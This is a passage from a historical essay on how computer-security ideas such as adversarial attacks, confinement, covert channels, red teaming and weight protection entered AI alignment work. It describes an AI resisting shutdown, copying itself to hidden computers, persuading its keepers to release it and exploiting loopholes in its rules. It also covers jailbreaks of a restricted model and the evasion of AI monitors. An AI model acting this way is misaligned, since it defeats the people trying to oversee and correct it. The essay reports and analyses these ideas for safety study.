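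The neglect caused problems. In 2016 five researchers proposed a defence called distillation, which made it hard for an attacker to tell which small changes would fool the system. The next year four of them, working with others, showed that an attacker could get around it by using a substitute network, much as Biggio's group had used copies of PDF classifiers. Biggio and Roli also objected to the habit of looking for the smallest change that fools a system. This is a good way to study a network, but a criminal has no reason to stop at the smallest change and would prefer the system to be confidently wrong.

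The two lines of work have since become more closely connected. *When AI reviews science* (2026), a paper on whether people can trust AI referees, cites the 2006 Berkeley paper and Biggio's work alongside the deep-learning papers.

None of the papers by Barreno, Nelson, Biggio and Szegedy mentions a machine with general or superhuman intelligence, and neither does the 2017 retrospective by Biggio and Roli. All of them treat the learning system as a target of attack or an object of study, with no aims of its own. The 2006 taxonomy covers attacks on a learner, so it does not include a learner that is itself the adversary. Biggio and Roli come closest to the concerns of AI safety at the end of their retrospective, where they say they want systems to recognise inputs unlike anything they have seen and, if necessary, ask a person for help.

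### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Other security researchers were trying to automate hacking. In October 2013 DARPA announced the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for machines that find and repair software flaws without human help. About a hundred teams registered, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, just before that year's DEF CON.

Each finalist's machine received the same unfamiliar programs, without the source code. It had to keep its own copies running, repair their flaws, and show that it could exploit the flaws in its rivals' copies. In each round, the score for a program was the product of three numbers:

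- availability, from 0 to 1, for how well the machine's own copy still worked
- security, which was 2 if no rival broke into that copy and 1 if one did
- evaluation, from 1 to 2, depending on how many of the six rivals the machine could break into.

A machine scored 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3 if its copy of the program worked fully, nobody had broken into that copy, and its attacks on three rivals had succeeded. A machine that protected its copy by making it useless scored nothing. Installing a repair also put the program out of service for a round, so a machine could do better by leaving a flaw alone if no rival seemed likely to find it. Yudkowsky's deep security would call for removing the weakness, but under these rules the machines had to weigh the benefit of a repair against the lost round of service.

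Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize even though it malfunctioned for part of the contest. It relied mostly on program-analysis methods that drew little on machine learning. Mayhem then entered DEF CON's own hacking contest against fourteen human teams and came last.

Hackers and journalists mostly discussed the contest as a match between people and machines, and often compared it to computer chess. On the day of the final, Eckersley and two colleagues at the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked instead whether research like this needed a safety protocol. They admired the contest, and DARPA had used a special operating system so that the attacks would not work on ordinary computers. But they worried about what people might do with later hacking machines that lacked this restriction, or what those machines might do by accident. Neither danger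 required a machine to be generally intelligent. Later that month the third-placed team, Shellphish, published its machine's code.

### Automated bug-finding in 2025 and 2026

DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in August 2025. The entrants used language models to search real open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. The seven finalists together found 54 of the planted flaws, repaired 43 of them, and found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

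By then such systems were also working outside contests. In 2025 a system from the company XBOW topped the American ranking on HackerOne, a site where companies pay people to report flaws. In January 2026 the OpenSSL project, whose software's flaws Dai had cited against Szabo, fixed twelve more, all found by the company AISLE using AI. That April Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had stopped paying for reports in January 2026 after people sent them too many worthless ones written by AI.

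These systems weaken Dai's argument for pessimism about defence, which is that an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. If a machine finds 99 of a program's 100 flaws and the makers fix those before release, an attacker with the same machine may find nothing, because the machine will probably miss the same flaw again. This doesn't work as well for software already in use, because the attacker can start searching as soon as the maker does, and the maker also has to get everybody to install the repair.

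### Security in the research priorities of 2015

AI researchers listed security among the needs of advanced AI in 2015, the second year of the Cyber Grand Challenge. In early January, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, held a conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the institute called for research on how to get the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. The version in AI Magazine (2015) listed computer security and formal methods among the fields that should contribute. Galef (2015) reported in *January 2015 Newsletter* that Elon Musk gave $10 million for a research programme.

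A longer document with the research priorities themselves (2015) accompanied the letter. In the published version, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) divide the work of making AI robust into four parts, which a spam filter can illustrate:

- *Verification* asks "Did I build the system right?" An engineer might prove that the filter calculates its scores exactly as the design requires.
- *Validity* asks "Did I build the right system?" A filter can follow its design perfectly and still hide mail that its owner wanted to read.
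- *Security* means preventing people without permission from manipulating the system, as the Berkeley attackers did with their word lists.
- *Control* asks "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" The owner of a spam filter can retrain it or turn it off.

SpamBayes shows why security should be a separate item on the list. The program did what its designers intended and worked well on honest mail, but an attacker could ruin it with 101 emails. The dangers that most worried MIRI come under validity and control, and they would remain even if nobody attacked the system.

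For the near term, the document says much what any security researcher would, that AI systems will become targets and that attackers will use AI. It cites the SAFE project that Muehlhauser had asked about. For the long term, it says it is unclear whether AI will make security easier or harder overall. Like Szabo, it points to cryptography, where defenders have the advantage, as some reason for optimism. It also suggests that if validity and control remain unsolved, researchers may need containers for AI systems that might behave badly, and it cites Yampolskiy on how to build them. Designers would have to defend a container against the system inside it as well as against outsiders, and the document says this will raise interesting questions for computer security.

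The invitation came almost entirely from outside computer security. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, listed prominent early signatories including Stuart Russell, the founders of DeepMind, Nick Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. None of those listed was known mainly for work in computer security.

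## Bruce Schneier and Ross Anderson on thinking machines in 2015

Bruce Schneier and Ross Anderson, two leading security specialists, each published a short essay on advanced AI in January 2015, the same month as the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Anderson was professor of security engineering at Cambridge and well known for his work on the economics of security. Both were answering the annual question that the website Edge put to a large group of scientists, writers and artists. That year's question was "What do you think about machines that think?", and nearly 200 people answered.

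According to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, the prompt mentioned Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence", existential risks and Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race. Schneier and Anderson both chose to write about other subjects.

### A lawbreaker that nobody can punish

Schneier's *When Thinking Machines Break The Law* (2015) begins with a shopping program. For an exhibition, two Swiss artists gave the program $100 a week in bitcoin to buy random items from an anonymous online market. It bought fake designer jeans and a baseball cap with a hidden camera, but also ten ecstasy tablets and a fake Hungarian passport.

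Courts normally blame the person who controls a machine, as they blame the burglar and not the lockpick. Schneier thought blame would become harder to assign as machines became more autonomous. If a military drone kills a crowd of civilians by mistake, the person at fault could be the officer who entered the mission, the programmers whose software misidentified the people, or the programmers whose software decided to fire. The drone might also have rewritten its own software after learning from the rest of the fleet. In Schneier's last scenario, the drone gives up its allegiance to the country that built it.

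Schneier then argued that the legal system does not really prevent crime. The police catch criminals afterwards, and the punishment deters other people. Even door locks work only because law and custom keep most people honest. A machine would feel no shame, and he could see no sense in fining it or locking it up. Threatening to destroy it would have no effect either, unless somebody had deliberately programmed it to preserve itself. He compared this to the attacks of 11 September 2001, when people had to think about attackers who did not expect to live to face trial.

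If a thief would pay $50,000 to avoid a punishment and has a one-in-ten chance of receiving it, his expected loss is $5,000, so stealing a $3,000 watch is not worth the risk. If a machine loses nothing by being punished, its expected loss is zero even when the police catch it every time, so hiring more police would not raise it.

But punishment can incapacitate as well as deter. A burglar in prison cannot break into houses, whether or not he minds being there, and a machine that is switched off cannot buy ecstasy. Schneier left out incapacitation, although switching off a dangerous machine is the obvious response and requires only that people be able to do it.

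### What he shared with alignment researchers

Schneier agreed with MIRI that it is difficult to give machines good values. People were already talking about programming morality into them, he wrote, and "we're certainly going to get it wrong." Yudkowsky, in his own answer, called this difficulty the value-loading problem. Stuart Russell complained that AI researchers treated a machine's goals as somebody else's responsibility, and he wanted machines that could learn what people value. Schneier assumed such efforts would fail and asked how courts would cope. Yudkowsky and Russell wanted to solve the problem first, because they thought a sufficiently capable machine with the wrong goals might wipe out humanity.

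They would also have disputed what Schneier wrote about self-preservation. Steve Omohundro, a MIRI adviser, argued in the same collection that most systems will pursue their goals better if they prevent people from turning them off, get more money and make copies of themselves. A robot that delivers parcels cannot deliver any while it is off, so staying on helps it meet its goal even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself.

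If Omohundro is right, Schneier was too pessimistic about deterrence, since a fine or a threat of shutdown would matter to such a robot. But the robot would also have a reason to hide its crimes, or to copy itself to a computer the police don't know about. A threat works only when the person making it can carry it out, a difficulty Carl Shulman had also raised in reply to Szabo's faith in law.

Schneier treats his rogue drone as a criminal in a society that otherwise continues much as before. He reposted the essay on his blog on 23 January, and one of the first readers to reply, wiredog, wrote that "legal culpability is the least of your problems" if a fleet of intelligent drones has no allegiance, because the fleet would then be Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate people in the *Terminator* films.

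### Readers ask who should pay

Schneier's blog post drew 85 comments, and most of the early ones were about liability. Readers compared the owner of a machine to a parent, a dog owner, a commanding officer and the owner of a dangerous ox in the Book of Exodus. One reader, wumpus, thought American courts had settled the matter with the Morris worm, a program that spread out of control and disrupted much of the internet in 1988. The court held its programmer responsible and not the owners of the computers it ran on. (He was the son of the Robert Morris who later confirmed that somebody had used a covert channel.)

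These readers had found a real gap in the essay, because even if a fine doesn't deter a machine, fining its owner gives somebody a reason to keep it under control. Jeff argued that the person who deploys a machine should be liable, because that person has the last clear chance to prevent harm. Sancho_P objected that this would let manufacturers sell dangerous machines and leave the buyers to pay. Lawyers have long argued about such questions with cars and medicines, and they can probably manage with robots too. The Swiss authorities seized the shopping program and its purchases, then returned everything except the ecstasy and did not charge the artists.

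Liability works less well when the possible damage is much larger than the owner's wealth. Suppose a machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $1 million. A precaution that removes the danger is worth buying at $100,000. But an owner who has only $1 million cannot lose more than that, so his expected loss is $1,000, and he will not buy it. Compulsory insurance can partly fix this problem, but not fully for a catastrophe that would also destroy the insurer and the court.

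The owner may also be hard to find. When Schneier wrote a short post about the criminal uses of AI the following year, a reader called Clive suggested that a criminal could create a "digital patsy", an AI that commits a crime, such as manipulating a share price, but has no information about who set it to work. The criminal could then profit from the price change like any other investor. Another reader, Clive Robinson, replied that investigators might identify the culprit from changes in the program's code.

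Robinson had raised a different difficulty under the 2015 essay. A machine that follows fixed rules can get stuck in a situation its designer did not foresee, so engineers add some randomness to free it. That randomness may make it do something dangerous in another unforeseen situation. Since no designer can guarantee safety in every case, he asked whether it would be reasonable to hold the designer liable.

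Two other comments were closer to the concerns of AI safety. Monty suggested building machines that people can punish, so that they would fit into existing society. That would require correctly giving a machine a particular motive, which Schneier expected people to fail at. Brandioch Conner told Schneier that "Punishment is not security," because security means reducing the number of people able to do harm. The criticism was fair, since the essay did not mention access controls, sandboxes or any other way of stopping a machine before it does harm.

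### Anderson's forest

Anderson rejected the premise of the question. He predicted that the "coming shock" would be from machines that use AI to improve people's perception, not from "machines that think."

Anderson wrote that for millions of years people who tried to deceive each other did so on equal terms, because they had the same eyes and much the same brains. Men still show their class with a tailored jacket or their wealth with a big watch, and their Neolithic ancestors would have understood both signals. Computers changed this because everybody now leaves a trail of data that AI can analyse. Anderson cited the psychologist Michal Kosinski's finding that four Facebook "likes" were enough, on average, to tell whether a person was straight or gay. He compared people to animals in a forest where everyone sees in black and white. When a predator arrives that sees in colour, half of each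 animal's camouflage stops working, and the animal does not know which half.

A system that predicts sexual orientation will also make mistakes. Suppose 40 men in a group of 1,000 are gay, and the system correctly labels 90 percent of both the gay and the straight men. It will label 36 gay men and 96 straight men as gay, so nearly three in four of the men it picks out will be straight. An advertiser can tolerate that error rate. In a country that punishes homosexuality, the same system would endanger everyone it picks out, including the straight men.

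Anderson was mostly interested in who would have AI tools that extend what people can see. If a policeman's glasses show him your arrest record, he asked, can you see whether anybody has complained about his brutality? People who depend on such tools would also have to trust them, and he expected governments and advertisers to influence what the tools show. "How else will the system be paid for?" he asked. His essay is titled *He Who Pays the AI Calls the Tune* in the book of collected answers.

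This worry differs from MIRI's, although both are about whose interests a machine serves. An AI that does exactly what its makers intend would be aligned by the usual definition, but it could still show you whatever an advertiser had paid for. Anderson left out the case in which the machine serves nobody's interests.

Anderson used the forest again in *The Threat*, a 2017 conversation with Edge. *A Conversation With Ross Anderson* (Voit, 2017), a blog post, reproduces the passage, in which the predators are people who make full use of digital tools and their prey are those "still stuck in meatspace". Anderson also recalled that thirty years earlier his field had properly understood only cryptography and the protection of operating systems. The rest was "a vast fog of wishful thinking, snake oil, and bad engineering." Someone who remembered that might reasonably have been slow to make claims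 about superintelligence. Anderson died in 2024, and his Cambridge colleague Frank Stajano edited a memorial volume, *Rossfest Festschrift* (2025).

### The other answers

The contributor list for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) describes Schneier as a Harvard fellow and author. Anderson is the only contributor whose description mentions security. MIRI picked out 32 answers by computer scientists and software engineers. Anderson and Schneier wrote two of them, and no one known mainly for security wrote any of the other 30.

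In one of those 30 answers, Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, argued that people could prevent an intelligence explosion by limiting the resources that a system may give to the machines it designs. Some people feared that a devious system would persuade its keepers to give it more, but he thought such limits were easy in practice because engineers set them every day when they test new devices. Security researchers had found limits of this kind less simple. In Jonathan Millen's story, a program had used one such limit, a disk quota, to leak secrets. Dietterich's claim needed a reply from a security researcher, but neither Schneier nor Anderson wrote about containing an AI, and it went unanswered in the collection.

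Joscha Bach had told hackers in 2013 that AI added no new danger, but by 2015 he was more worried. He wrote that AIs could become "self-perfecting" and outperform people in every respect, though not overnight, and that large organisations would have to use them or face extinction. He still expected the machines to start with their owners' motives.

### A bomb in everybody's back pocket

That autumn Schneier ran a study group at Harvard's Berkman Center called *Catastrophic Risk* (2015). It met on six Monday evenings between 14 September and 30 November. The Berkman Klein Center's *Call for Participants* invited students and non-students from any discipline to apply for roughly 16 to 20 places.

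Schneier started from the idea that technology keeps increasing the harm one person can do. He thought the natural end of this trend was "a nuclear bomb in everybody's back pocket", or a printer that could make a germ able to wipe out a species. He asked whether society was possible if its most extreme member could kill everyone else, and whether totalitarian control was the only way to prevent it. He also wondered whether this was why nobody had met extraterrestrials.

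According to the Edge essay, locks work because most people are honest. The study group considered what happens when the honesty of most people is not enough. If seven billion people had such a weapon and an average of one in a billion used it each year, there would be about seven attacks a year, and the chance of a year without any would be less than one in a thousand. Deterrence would have to work on almost everyone, including people who want to die.

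This is close to Bill Joy's argument of 2000. Like Joy, Schneier gave AI no special place, listing it with biotechnology, nanotechnology, drones and computer attacks. Here he treated AI as a weapon that people use, whereas the drone in his Edge essay made its own decisions.

### The workshop of February 2016

On 19 February 2016 Schneier helped convene a one-day workshop at Harvard Law School with the physicists Max Tegmark and Marin Soljačić and the law professor Jonathan Zittrain. Tegmark was a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and a leading advocate of AI safety. Bates summarised the four sessions in *Computers Gone Wild* without saying who made which remark.

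The first session was about jobs and financial markets. Participants discussed flash crashes, in which automated trading makes prices collapse and recover within minutes. Some were surprised that crashes did not happen more often, and that markets recovered so quickly. Somebody answered that a librarian had lost half her retirement savings in three minutes. The group thought finance would give early warning of the problems AI would cause elsewhere, because finance changes quickly and affects so many people.

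The second session covered algorithms that help judges decide on bail and parole, and the third covered autonomous weapons. In a poll, nearly everyone wanted governments to negotiate a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. One participant wanted no restrictions on AI development. The group could not decide whether the weapons were worrying because they were "too smart" or "too stupid" to obey the laws of war. It agreed that a treaty would be hard to enforce, since perhaps only the user of a weapon would know whether it was choosing its own targets.

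The last session, on human-level AI, began with a presentation of research that the Future of Life Institute was funding. Participants disagreed about when such AI would arrive, with some doubting it ever would, and about whether it could escape its makers' control. Those who thought it could escape argued that a general system learns new tasks instead of following fixed instructions, and might act to preserve itself or to get the resources it needs for a task. That was Omohundro's point, and it contradicts what Schneier had written a year earlier about machines that lack a self-preservation function.

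Others replied that existing systems could be just as dangerous once they were out in the world, because criminals could tamper with their code. Someone suggested applying ideas for controlling human-level AI to these systems. Several participants wanted more research on safety and on aligning AI with human values, and the group also recommended that lawyers study liability.

Schneier, who helped to organise the meeting, is the only one of the 22 people listed who is described as a security specialist. The Anderson on the list is Kenneth Anderson, a law professor, not Ross Anderson. Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna and Richard Mallah, all from the Future of Life Institute, represented AI safety.

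### Schneier's views since then

Schneier did not become an advocate of alignment research. In October 2016 he wrote, in *Malicious AI*, that it was "not hard to imagine the criminal possibilities" of AI. A reader called Alison objected to the title because she thought such programs would seldom aim to hurt anyone. She thought "sociopathic AI" would be a better name, since they would try to benefit their owners without regard to the effect on other people.

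Schneier's longest discussion is *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021). He wrote that he was not assuming a "singularity" or a malicious machine like Skynet. He found the research on keeping general AI from destroying humanity fascinating, but thought its practical applications were "probably decades away". That estimate was much too long. Chatbots that could handle a very wide range of subjects appeared in 2022, and by 2026 their makers were spending a good deal on alignment.

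Schneier's main idea has lasted better. He defined a hack as something that a system's rules allow but its designers did not intend, and he applied the term beyond computers. Big companies hack the tax code, for instance, when they move profits through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries. He expected AIs to find such loopholes much faster than people can, without anyone intending harm. He cited the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed cars to reduce their emissions only during tests. An AI told to maximise performance and pass the test might find the same trick without recognising it as cheating.

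This is the problem of the hospital AI that shortens its waiting list by removing names. Schneier had arrived at the central example of alignment research by thinking about tax lawyers. He was more interested than MIRI in how to repair such flaws. A software company can fix a known bug quickly, but a legislature is slow to fix a law. A mistake in the American tax law of 2017 gave some bereaved military families unexpected tax bills of $10,000 or more. Everyone agreed it was a mistake, but nearly four years later Congress still had not fixed it. An AI that found a hundred loopholes in an afternoon would be finding them far faster than any legislature could close them.

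He also described an experiment that bears on whether an AI could persuade people to let it out of confinement, which Miller and his co-authors had thought implausible. Researchers at Georgia Tech had a robot guide 26 people through a building and deliberately made it do this badly. In a simulated emergency soon afterwards, all 26 still followed it. When it pointed to a dark room with no clear exit, most of them obeyed instead of leaving through the door they had come in by. These people were untrained and in a hurry, so they are a poor substitute for laboratory staff, but they followed the robot even though it did not try to persuade them.

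In May 2023 Schneier signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A few days later he explained on his blog that he did not think AI would make people extinct. He had taken the statement to mean that AI was roughly the same kind of risk as the other two, one to take seriously but not panic about. His explanation is a reason not to treat a list of signatures as a survey of what people believe.

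In October 2023, an essay on Schneier on Security described the public argument about AI risk as "a contest about control and power". The essay advised readers to look past each faction's immediate claims to what would follow if its view prevailed. That advice is useful for policy, but it does not help anyone decide whether the claims are true, because people can profit from a fear that may still be justified.

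Since then Schneier has written mostly about government. *Upcoming Book on AI and Democracy* announced his book with Nathan Sanders, published in 2025, about what happens when AI writes laws, settles disputes and advises voters. A later essay, *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, dismisses AI overlords as a common device of science fiction and calls the reality "much more prosaic", because AI is entering government one programme at a time.

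In June 2026 Schneier wrote about Anthropic's Fable 5, which he called the "supposed safe version" of a more dangerous model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* reports how soon people got around the restrictions meant to prevent its use in computer attacks. Three days after the release, the American government used its export-control powers to bar foreigners from the model. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it temporarily shut everyone out. As many of Schneier's readers had expected in 2015, the government could give orders to the company and did not need a way to punish the machine, though this works only as long as the company can still switch the machine off.

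## Which security ideas entered alignment work and which did not

By 2015 alignment writers had taken up the security mindset, confinement and the history of covert channels, and they usually credited the security researchers who had the ideas first. They made much less use of the security field's methods for getting flaws found, reported and fixed in real products, though alignment work has since adopted most of these methods.

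| Idea | Alignment writers up to 2015 | How the meaning changed | Later history and likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security mindset | Cited Schneier | An outside attacker became a search inside the system | Still in use, and still disputed |
| Confinement | Yampolskiy cited Lampson | Stopping leaks became stopping an AI from influencing anyone | Sandboxes for AI agents; practical need |
| Covert channels | MIRI cited Lampson and interviewed Schell and Millen | A kind of leak became a reason to start research early | Limits on data leaving AI companies; practical need |
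| Red teaming | Little used | Breaking into an organisation became provoking a model | Routine since about 2022; practical need |
| Protecting model weights | Hardly discussed | A trade secret became a dangerous ability | Company policy; early contacts and practical need |
| Least authority | Szabo and Miller urged it, with little effect | Little change | Permissions for AI agents; practical need |
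| Security economics | Dai used it; others reinvented part of it | Careless banks became racing AI developers | Arguments over who pays evaluators; practical need |
| Vulnerability disclosure | Ignored | The maker may have no repair to offer | Flaw reports to AI companies; practical need |
| Records of incidents | Ignored | Misbehaving models joined break-ins and crashes | Databases and company reports; practical need |
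| Evaluation against a published standard | Ignored | Evaluators came back before the standard did | Outside evaluators in 2026; practical need |

MIRI had no product, customers or attackers, but researchers can use the first three ideas without them. Least authority requires a program to restrict, disclosure requires a maker who can repair the flaw, and a record of incidents requires that some have happened, so most of the gaps are unsurprising. The absence of security economics is surprising, because it applies to any organisation that might cut corners, including one that has not built anything yet.

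Alignment researchers also left out parts of the security ideas they borrowed. Engineers can close a covert channel like Millen's by giving each program a fixed share of the disk, so that one program's use reveals nothing to another. MIRI had no need for such techniques and kept only the story of researchers who started early. The confinement problem became harder when applied to AI. Lampson's program could only leak information, whereas the AI that Yampolskiy wanted to confine could also argue with its keepers, which a disk quota cannot prevent.

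### Stolen weights and hired attackers

Alignment work before 2015 hardly discussed the theft of AI systems, perhaps because researchers imagined a Friendly AI that would go on caring about people no matter who owned the computer. A trained model consists mostly of its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who copies them gets the model without paying for the training, and can remove much of its good behaviour by training it a little further.

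The engineering of covert channels has turned out to be useful for protecting model weights. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, or 8 trillion bits. A thief with a gigabit connection could copy it in a little over two hours. At 100 bits per second, the rate that the Orange Book called high, copying it would take about 2,500 years. A speed limit protects weights very well because they are so large, though it does nothing for a secret as short as Millen's encryption key. In May 2025 Anthropic said it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. Such limits do not stop an employee from walking out with a disk, or a rival from training an imitation on the model's answers.

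Protecting model weights is the security idea most likely to have entered alignment work through the early contacts. Eckersley and Gillula discussed it with Open Philanthropy in 2016. In 2019 Muehlhauser and his colleague Claire Zabel urged people worried about AI to consider careers in information security. In 2024 the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security, based on how capable an attacker each level should stop. But a company with a model worth billions of dollars would have wanted to protect it even without those early contacts.

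Red teaming has a weaker link to the early contacts. A *red team* attacks an organisation at its request, as professional attackers did with DARPA's helicopter. AI companies took up the practice when they had chatbots that strangers could provoke. A tester might try to get a model to explain how to make a poison, which is more like tricking an employee than breaking into a network. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of its models before release since GPT-4 in 2023. Eckersley had recommended training systems on the cases that fool them, but there is no sign that the companies got the idea from him.

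The older kind of red teaming is also used in AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had a staff member spend three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The staff member found several new vulnerabilities.

### Who bears the loss

Ross Anderson asked in a 2015 essay who pays for an AI, and he had been asking similar questions about computers for years. In his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, he argued that insecurity comes from bad incentives at least as much as from weak technology. His first example was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics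 of fraud. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security.

Anderson's rule was to expect trouble wherever the people able to protect a system are not the people who suffer when it fails. Suppose fraudulent withdrawals cost £10 million a year, and better cash machines would prevent most of them for £2 million. A bank that has to refund its customers will buy the machines, but one that can leave the loss with its customers saves £2 million by doing nothing, however good its engineers are.

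Anderson explained bad software in the same way. In a market where most customers end up with the same product, the first company to enter tends to win, so it makes sense to ship early and "get it right by version 3". Customers who cannot judge quality make this worse. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof. Half the used cars for sale are good and worth $3,000, and the other half are bad and worth $1,000. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they offer $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. An AI company that spends money on safety has the same difficulty as the seller of a good car if its customers cannot tell that its product is safer.

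Anderson also quantified the attacker's advantage. He imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, who works for the IRA, tests it for 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. Brian, who defends the British army's computer, has 10 million hours of testing. Anderson wrote that Brian would find 100,000 bugs in a year, with a 10 percent chance that Paddy's was among them. His figures actually give 10,000 bugs and a 1 percent chance, so he understated the attacker's advantage.

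The calculation assumes that different testers find different bugs, which may not be true when attacker and defender search with the same AI. Anderson himself saw other ways to help Brian, the defender. One repair might remove a whole class of bugs, or engineers might make the critical part of the system small enough to check, as the seL4 team later did.

Security economics had its own workshop by June 2002, according to Anderson's *Security Economics*, but little of it reached alignment work. Dai used the economics of security to argue against Szabo, and Miller and his co-authors built their plan around it. MIRI mostly treated safety as something researchers had yet to discover, and said less about companies that might know how to make an AI safe but decline to pay for it.

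The closest alignment work to Anderson's was *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Taking precautions slows a team down, so each team is tempted to take fewer, and adding teams can increase the danger. Surprisingly, the danger also grows as the teams learn more about each other's progress. The paper seems to draw on game theory rather than on Anderson's work. Its problem is also harder than his, because a regulator can make a bank careful by making it pay for fraud, but in the model a disaster already hurts the team that causes it, and the team still takes the risk.

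The two groups probably came close to contact through Hal Finney, a cypherpunk and a regular on the Extropians list. Anderson thanked a Hal Finney, almost certainly the same person, for comments on early drafts of some of the founding work of security economics.

### Reporting flaws and failures

In *coordinated disclosure*, also called responsible disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it and gives them time to do so before publishing. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in software that many online shops use. On 1 March she tells the maker privately and says she will publish the details in 90 days. If the maker releases a fix on 20 May, the shops have ten days to install it before she publishes on 30 May. She publishes on that date even if the maker has done nothing.

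The disclosure deadline addresses the problem Anderson described. A software maker loses little when thieves rob its customers, so without a deadline it can ignore a report of a flaw. Many hackers of the 1990s preferred to publish flaws at once, which got the maker's attention but also helped the thieves. In 2000 CERT, a response centre that DARPA set up after the Morris worm, settled on a deadline of 45 days. Google's researchers chose 90 days in 2014.

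Security researchers who find a flaw tell the product's maker privately, then publish after a set period that gives the maker time to repair it. This practice didn't fit alignment research before 2015, when there was no maker to tell and no product to repair. When MIRI later began to worry about what it published, it adopted nearly the opposite rule. It announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its new research private by default, and it set no date for releasing it.

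Giving companies time to fix a flaw before publishing it only partly suits AI models. In 2023 researchers found strings of nonsense text that made chatbots from several companies break their rules, and they told the companies before publishing. The companies could block those strings, but nobody knew how to fix the underlying weakness, and nobody would have found a way in another 90 days. If anyone can download a model's weights, even a working fix reaches only the people who choose to install it.

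Security vocabulary, at least, has entered alignment work unchanged. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) includes a heading on "responsible disclosure periods" in its terms for outside assessors. The phrase probably came from people who handle ordinary software flaws, since alignment researchers had little use for it before.

Security specialists also keep records of what has gone wrong. The RISKS Digest started in 1985, and the CVE list, which numbers publicly known software vulnerabilities, in 1999. Yampolskiy's 2016 list of AI failures was an early attempt at a similar record for AI. The AI Incident Database followed in 2020, and its founders cited aviation as a model.

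By 2026 organisations were publishing reports on themselves. METR (2026) described two attacks on its own systems. In March thieves stole a key and ran up a large bill using public AI models. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through an opening METR had left exposed by mistake. METR called both cases near-misses and spent more on security. Near-misses are especially valuable if the first real accident with an AI might be one that nobody survives. These two also show a risk of outside evaluation, because an evaluator that holds an AI company's secrets gives attackers another place to steal them.

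OpenAI also reported cases of a different kind, in which its models reached the public internet while outsiders were testing their hacking abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access in its tests so that the models could look for tools as real attackers do. The security company Irregular had meant its tests to be isolated.

Least authority, which Miller had urged for ordinary programs, has returned mainly because AI agents now act on people's computers. In December 2026 six AI companies promised the American government that they would use controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They promised to monitor the models, which is less strict than withholding permission in the first place, as Polaris did.

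### Grades for evidence

The Orange Book was the American government's attempt to tell buyers how far they could trust a computer. The first edition appeared in August 1983, and the revised one, Department of Defense (1985), sorts systems into four divisions:

- **D** is for systems that evaluators have examined and that qualify for nothing better.
- **C** systems let users decide who may see their files, and keep a record of who did what.
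- **B** systems enforce multilevel security themselves, whatever their users want to share.
- **A** systems come with formal, mathematical evidence that the design enforces the rules.

Divisions B and C are split into finer classes. The top class, A1, requires no security features beyond those of B3, the class below it, so a maker earns the higher grade entirely by supplying better evidence.

The book also specified how much testing each grade required. For a C grade, at least two people tested the system for one to three months and devised at least five attacks of their own. For an A grade, at least three people tested it for three to six months, devised at least 25 attacks, and each spent at least 50 hours at the machine. The maker had to supply the source code, the complete design documents and staff who could answer questions. Evaluators told the maker privately about each flaw as they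 found it, so that the maker could remove it before the evaluation ended. A public report then gave the grade and the findings without any proprietary information, while details of the flaws stayed inside the government.

Anderson thought the Orange Book had one great virtue: the government evaluated the products it would rely on. The European equivalent made the seller pay for the evaluation, and the international scheme, the Common Criteria, kept this rule. Sellers could then shop around for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and thought the scheme had worked in none of them. Failures are more likely among disputed evaluations, so his experience does not show how often the scheme failed overall. He and Tyler Moore were harsher in a later paper, quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler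 Moore Paper* (2007), where they wrote that some schemes were so badly run that "approved" products were less secure than random ones.

The US government withdrew the Orange Book on 1 January 2000, according to the government's catalogue entry for the Department of Defense Computer Security Center's *DoD Rainbow Series* (1985). The Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, opened that July, so alignment researchers never worked while the book was in force. Muehlhauser interviewed Roger Schell, who is listed in the book as one of its original architects, but he was looking for examples of research that had started early. MIRI does not seem to have asked what an AI would need to earn a grade like those in the Orange Book.

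### Evaluators inside the companies

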